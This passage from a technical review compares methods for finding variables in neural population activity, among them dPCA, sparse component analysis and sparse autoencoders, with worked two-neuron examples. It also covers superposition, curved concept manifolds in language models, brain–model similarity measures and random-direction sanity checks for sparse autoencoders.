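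The condition-independent components accounted for 65–90% of the signal variance. Much of the activity of prefrontal neurons during a task therefore follows the task's time course, and most studies of selectivity subtract or ignore this activity.

The directions for different variables were mostly close to perpendicular, though 38 of 277 pairs (14%) overlapped significantly. We'd expect this if the population had enough dimensions for each variable. There is little sign of the crowding that superposition would cause, but the tasks had few variables.

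The interaction components also depend on which variables the experimenter chose. In the location task, the second stimulus appeared either in the same place as the first or opposite it. Its location was therefore determined by the first location and the correct decision together, so cells that signalled only the second location looked as if they mixed the two. In the rat tasks, reward depended on whether the odour and the choice matched, so the activity of reward cells also appeared as an interaction between odour and choice.

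Kobak and colleagues also looked for groups of neurons with similar weights on the components and found a single cluster in every dataset. Two of the datasets came from rat orbitofrontal cortex, where Hirokawa's team later reported distinct groups. This suggests that brain region alone doesn't explain why rat studies disagree about grouping, though a sample of a few hundred neurons may be too small to reveal weak groups.

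The method needs discrete variables and data for every combination of their values. Rats almost never made mistakes with pure odours, for example, so the researchers had to leave out the pure-odour trials. They needed about 100 neurons for satisfactory results. The number of interaction terms also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the method fails if the main directions for two variables coincide.

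*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* applies dPCA to goals and positions in a maze, then makes the components perpendicular, which can mix the variables again. In the two-neuron example, making the second decoder perpendicular to the first changes its output from a multiple of y to a multiple of 2.4x + 3y. The change is small only if the original directions are nearly perpendicular.

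### Three variables on two neurons

Now add a third variable, z, and let each variable be either on (1) or off (0):

- n₁ = 2x + y + z
- n₂ = x + 2y − z

The earlier formula for x now gives x + z. No other weights recover x, because they would have to cancel both y and z, and with two neurons only zero weights do that. If the variables are independent and equally variable, the best linear estimate of x is a third of n₁. This captures two-thirds of the variance of x, and the best estimates of y and z do equally well. In general, these shares add up to the number of neurons, so with 100 neurons and 1,000 such variables a linear readout captures 10% of each on average. dPCA would still produce a component for every variable, but each component would also contain other variables.

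As with two features on one neuron, making the variables rare helps only a readout with a threshold.

| Variables that are on | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 |
| z | 1 | −1 |
| y and z | 2 | 1 |

If at most one variable is on at a time, x is on when n₁ exceeds 1.5, y when n₂ exceeds 1.5, and z when n₂ falls below −0.5. This readout makes a mistake when y and z are on together, because they produce the same activity as x alone.

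### From labelled variables to learned dictionaries

Targeted dimensionality reduction is an alternative to dPCA that relies even more on labels. Kobak and colleagues explain that its original form regresses each neuron's rate on the task variables, then sums the neurons' rates weighted by the regression coefficients. In the first example, the coefficients for x are 2 and 1, so the sum is 2n₁ + n₂, or 5x + 4y. These sums separate the variables only if the variables' directions are perpendicular. The method also gives only one component per variable. In the vibration data, the stimulus and decision components together explained 22% of the variance, whereas six ordinary principal components explained 69%.

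Sparse component analysis needs no labels and resembles principal component analysis, but it favours components that are active only some of the time. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) used it on recordings of 1,257 and 864 motor cortex neurons in two monkeys that pushed on a fixed handle to match a changing target force. The method captured 94% as much variance as principal components. Groups of components were active during some ways of controlling force and silent during others.

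These recordings also weaken the case that a small fixed set of patterns drives motor cortex. The force had only one direction, yet it took more than 75 principal components to explain 90% of the variance. This count comes from ordinary principal component analysis, so it doesn't depend on the sparse method. Groups of force profiles shared only about half of their dimensions, far less than Gallego and colleagues had found for different wrist tasks. Amematsro and colleagues suggest that the wrist tasks overlapped more because they reused the same skills.

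A sparse autoencoder goes further by allowing more components than neurons. As Shi and colleagues set it out, it turns an activity pattern h into

- z = ReLU(Uh + b)
- ĥ = Dz + c

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one dictionary unit, and the matching column of D is that unit's direction. Training adjusts U, D, b and c so that ĥ is close to h while few units are active, either by penalising activity or by keeping only the largest values. The aim is the same as in the sparse coding model of V1, but the activities come from one weighted sum and a threshold, as in the three-variable example, instead of from competition.

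| Method | Labels | Number of components | Readout | Combinations of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted dimensionality reduction | Needed | One per variable | Weighted sum | Left out of the original form |
| dPCA | Needed for every combination | Several per variable | Weighted sum | Separate interaction components |
| Sparse component analysis | Not needed | Chosen by the researcher | Weighted sum | Any pattern that is active only some of the time |
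| Sparse autoencoder | Not needed | Usually many more than the units it reads | Weighted sum and threshold | May become new features |

How a method treats combinations of variables matters most for mixed selectivity. Suppose activity is the sum of x for the picture and y for the rule, each 1 or −1. A sparse autoencoder with four units could learn one for each picture and one for each rule, with two active at a time and a total activity of 2. It could instead learn one for each combination of picture and rule, with only one active at a time, at 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. dPCA would correctly find two variables and no interaction, while the autoencoder would produce four combined features even though the population has no nonlinear mixing.

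The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. With ten pictures and ten rules, separate features need 20 units and combinations need 100, so a larger dictionary can have units for combinations where a smaller one represents pictures and rules separately. In language models, a specific unit can also replace a general one in some contexts, which researchers call absorption. One remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity by themselves, which keeps the general units useful. Shi and colleagues report that, in a test on features for the first letter of a word, it cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance.

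### Sparse autoencoders on neural data

Recordings from a standard task contain too few conditions to train a sparse autoencoder. The two-object memory task had 24, so a dictionary with one unit for each condition's average response could reconstruct all 24 averages perfectly, whatever code the neurons used. Useful training data would need thousands of varied inputs.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) got round this by training an autoencoder on a network that had learned from recordings. The network, a transformer called POYO+, was trained on data from 256 mice to predict what a mouse is seeing and doing from activity in its visual cortex. The autoencoder recoded the 64 numbers that the network computes just before its final output, using 192 dictionary units, and the best version kept only the 20 most active units at a time. The researchers analysed recordings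 from V1 made while the mice watched moving gratings.

Accuracy for the direction and speed of the gratings fell from about 45% to just over 40%, where chance was 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed. The median dictionary unit responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for the network's own units. Some dictionary units responded to recordings from only one genetic type of inhibitory neuron, though the network was never trained to identify cell types. Removing the units associated with a variable impaired the network's ability to process it.

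The removal experiment shows that the network uses these features, but not that mouse neurons do. The selectivity comparison is also less informative than it looks, because keeping only 20 of 192 units active makes each unit more selective by design, and the researchers mapped each unit's preferences using the network's predictions, not the gratings the mice saw.

Theory suggests when a dictionary could recover real features. Zhou and Klindt studied networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on a limited number of combinations of sparse hidden variables. If a layer has at least as many units as there are combinations, its useful activity is a weighted sum of the variables, which is the form an autoencoder assumes. In simulations with eight combinations, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones when the layer had fewer than eight units, and both were nearly perfect when it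 had eight or more. Neuroscientists don't know whether a given brain area meets this condition.

### Curved variables

A sparse autoencoder describes activity with straight directions, but some variables trace curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week on a loop and colours on a curved surface. Moving the model's activity from its average for "Wednesday" towards its average for "Thursday" gradually changed the probabilities of its output words, so the model uses at least some of this geometry.

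A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. Four units, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, with two active at a time. Alternatively, many units can each cover a short arc, as head-direction cells do. With eight evenly spaced units and one active at a time, the average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius, and with 16 it is about 1.3%. Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second tiling. A researcher who inspected the eight-unit tiling one unit at a time would find eight separate features and could easily miss the circle.

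In their simulations, which embedded known manifolds in 128 dimensions, capture worked best when about four units were active per input, matching the true number of manifolds in each mixture. With fewer active units, unrelated units shared pieces of the same manifold. With more, the dictionary represented each point redundantly. In real models they found a mix of capture and tiling, which they call dilution.

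They could often recover the manifolds by grouping units according to how often the units were active together or excluded one another. Comparing only the units' directions, as earlier work had done, was not always enough. However, they warn that units with mixed selectivity make the grouping unreliable.

### Comparing brains with models

Neuroscientists often judge how closely a network resembles a brain area by comparing their responses to the same images. Representational similarity analysis measures how alike the responses to each pair of images are within each system, then correlates these similarities across the two systems. Centred kernel alignment is a related measure, and a third approach uses linear regression to predict one system's responses from the other's. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that all three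 can give low scores to systems with identical features.

Let G be a table of the overlaps between every pair of feature directions in a system. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the first two measures both come close to

Σ(G₁ × G₂) / √(ΣG₁² × ΣG₂²)

where the sums run over matching entries of the tables. The features themselves don't appear in the formula. Suppose two networks each hold four rare features, f₁ to f₄, on two neurons.

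| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | f₁ − f₂ | f₃ − f₄ |
| B | f₁ − f₃ | f₂ − f₄ |

Rectifiers can read all four features from either network, but the networks' tables of overlaps match only on the diagonal, so the formula gives 4/8, or 0.5. Two networks without superposition, each with one neuron for each of three features, score 0.67 when they have only two features in common. The measure therefore gives a higher score to networks that share some of their features than to networks that share all of them.

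If two systems of m neurons represent the same n features along independent random directions, their similarity score is roughly m/(m + n). With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the score is about 0.09. In simulated networks, Liu and colleagues compared the recovered features instead of the raw activity, and the score stayed near 1 until the networks became too narrow for recovery. Autoencoders trained without knowing the true features restored only part of the similarity. In pretrained vision models, similarity was also higher for autoencoder features than for raw activity, which is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it.

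Random directions are a worst case, since two networks trained in similar ways may arrange their features similarly. A low score is also not an error if the question is whether a linear readout could use the two systems interchangeably. When comparing brains with models, however, a low score is ambiguous because it could reflect different features or different packing. Recording only a small sample of neurons has the same effect as packing. Longon and colleagues improved predictions of human voxels by recoding networks, which fits this account.

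### What dictionary learning has to answer for

The result that most challenges sparse autoencoders comes from a control with random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard autoencoders with versions that freeze only the decoder or only the encoder at its random starting values, and with a third version whose decoder directions can move only slightly. The frozen versions reconstructed activity somewhat worse than the standard ones, but the third version matched and sometimes beat them.

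In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the controls scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90 when a language model had to predict a unit's activity from a verbal description. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a named concept from a single unit, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing a specific fact in the model by editing units. The gap widened to 3–8% when a probe could use five units.

Tests with known features also give reasons for doubt. In one simulation, 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features closely matched a direction in the dictionary. Another type recovered 99.9% of the features under the same conditions. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, and neuroscientists would also need to test their methods on data with known features. A related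 reason for caution is Klindt and colleagues' finding that clusters beat single units even in an untrained network.

The random controls still train their thresholds and one of the two sets of weights, so they don't show that training is useless. They also did much worse on a stricter test, which used a task where a small language model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Editing a few units of a trained autoencoder changed the model's answer as intended much more reliably than editing units with random directions. Autoencoders also recover much more from a transformer trained on chess games than from an untrained one, scoring 0.48 and 0.11 on a test of how well their units identified the state of the board. But linear probes trained to identify the board state scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed much of the information about the board.

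Bhalla and colleagues use geometry to explain two other complaints about sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries trained from different starting points often disagree, as we would expect if many sets of units could cover the same curve equally well. Changing one unit often has erratic effects on a model, perhaps because it pushes the activity off the curve. These explanations are plausible, but they don't account for why random directions score so well, and they make the theory harder to refute unless researchers can predict in advance which units belong to the same manifold.

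Autoencoders also favour whatever varies most. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 units on a high-variance direction with little effect on the language model's output. When researchers also trained the autoencoder to preserve the output, it used only two units for that direction. In prefrontal cortex, the time course that all conditions share would likely cause the same problem, because it accounts for most of the variance but carries no information about which condition the animal is in.

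A code can be easier for people to interpret without being closer to the brain's. *From superposition to sparse codes* describes a 2012 study that recoded word representations sparsely. People's precision in a test of whether the dimensions made sense rose from 46% to 92%, but the sparse code predicted brain scans and behaviour about as well as the dense one.
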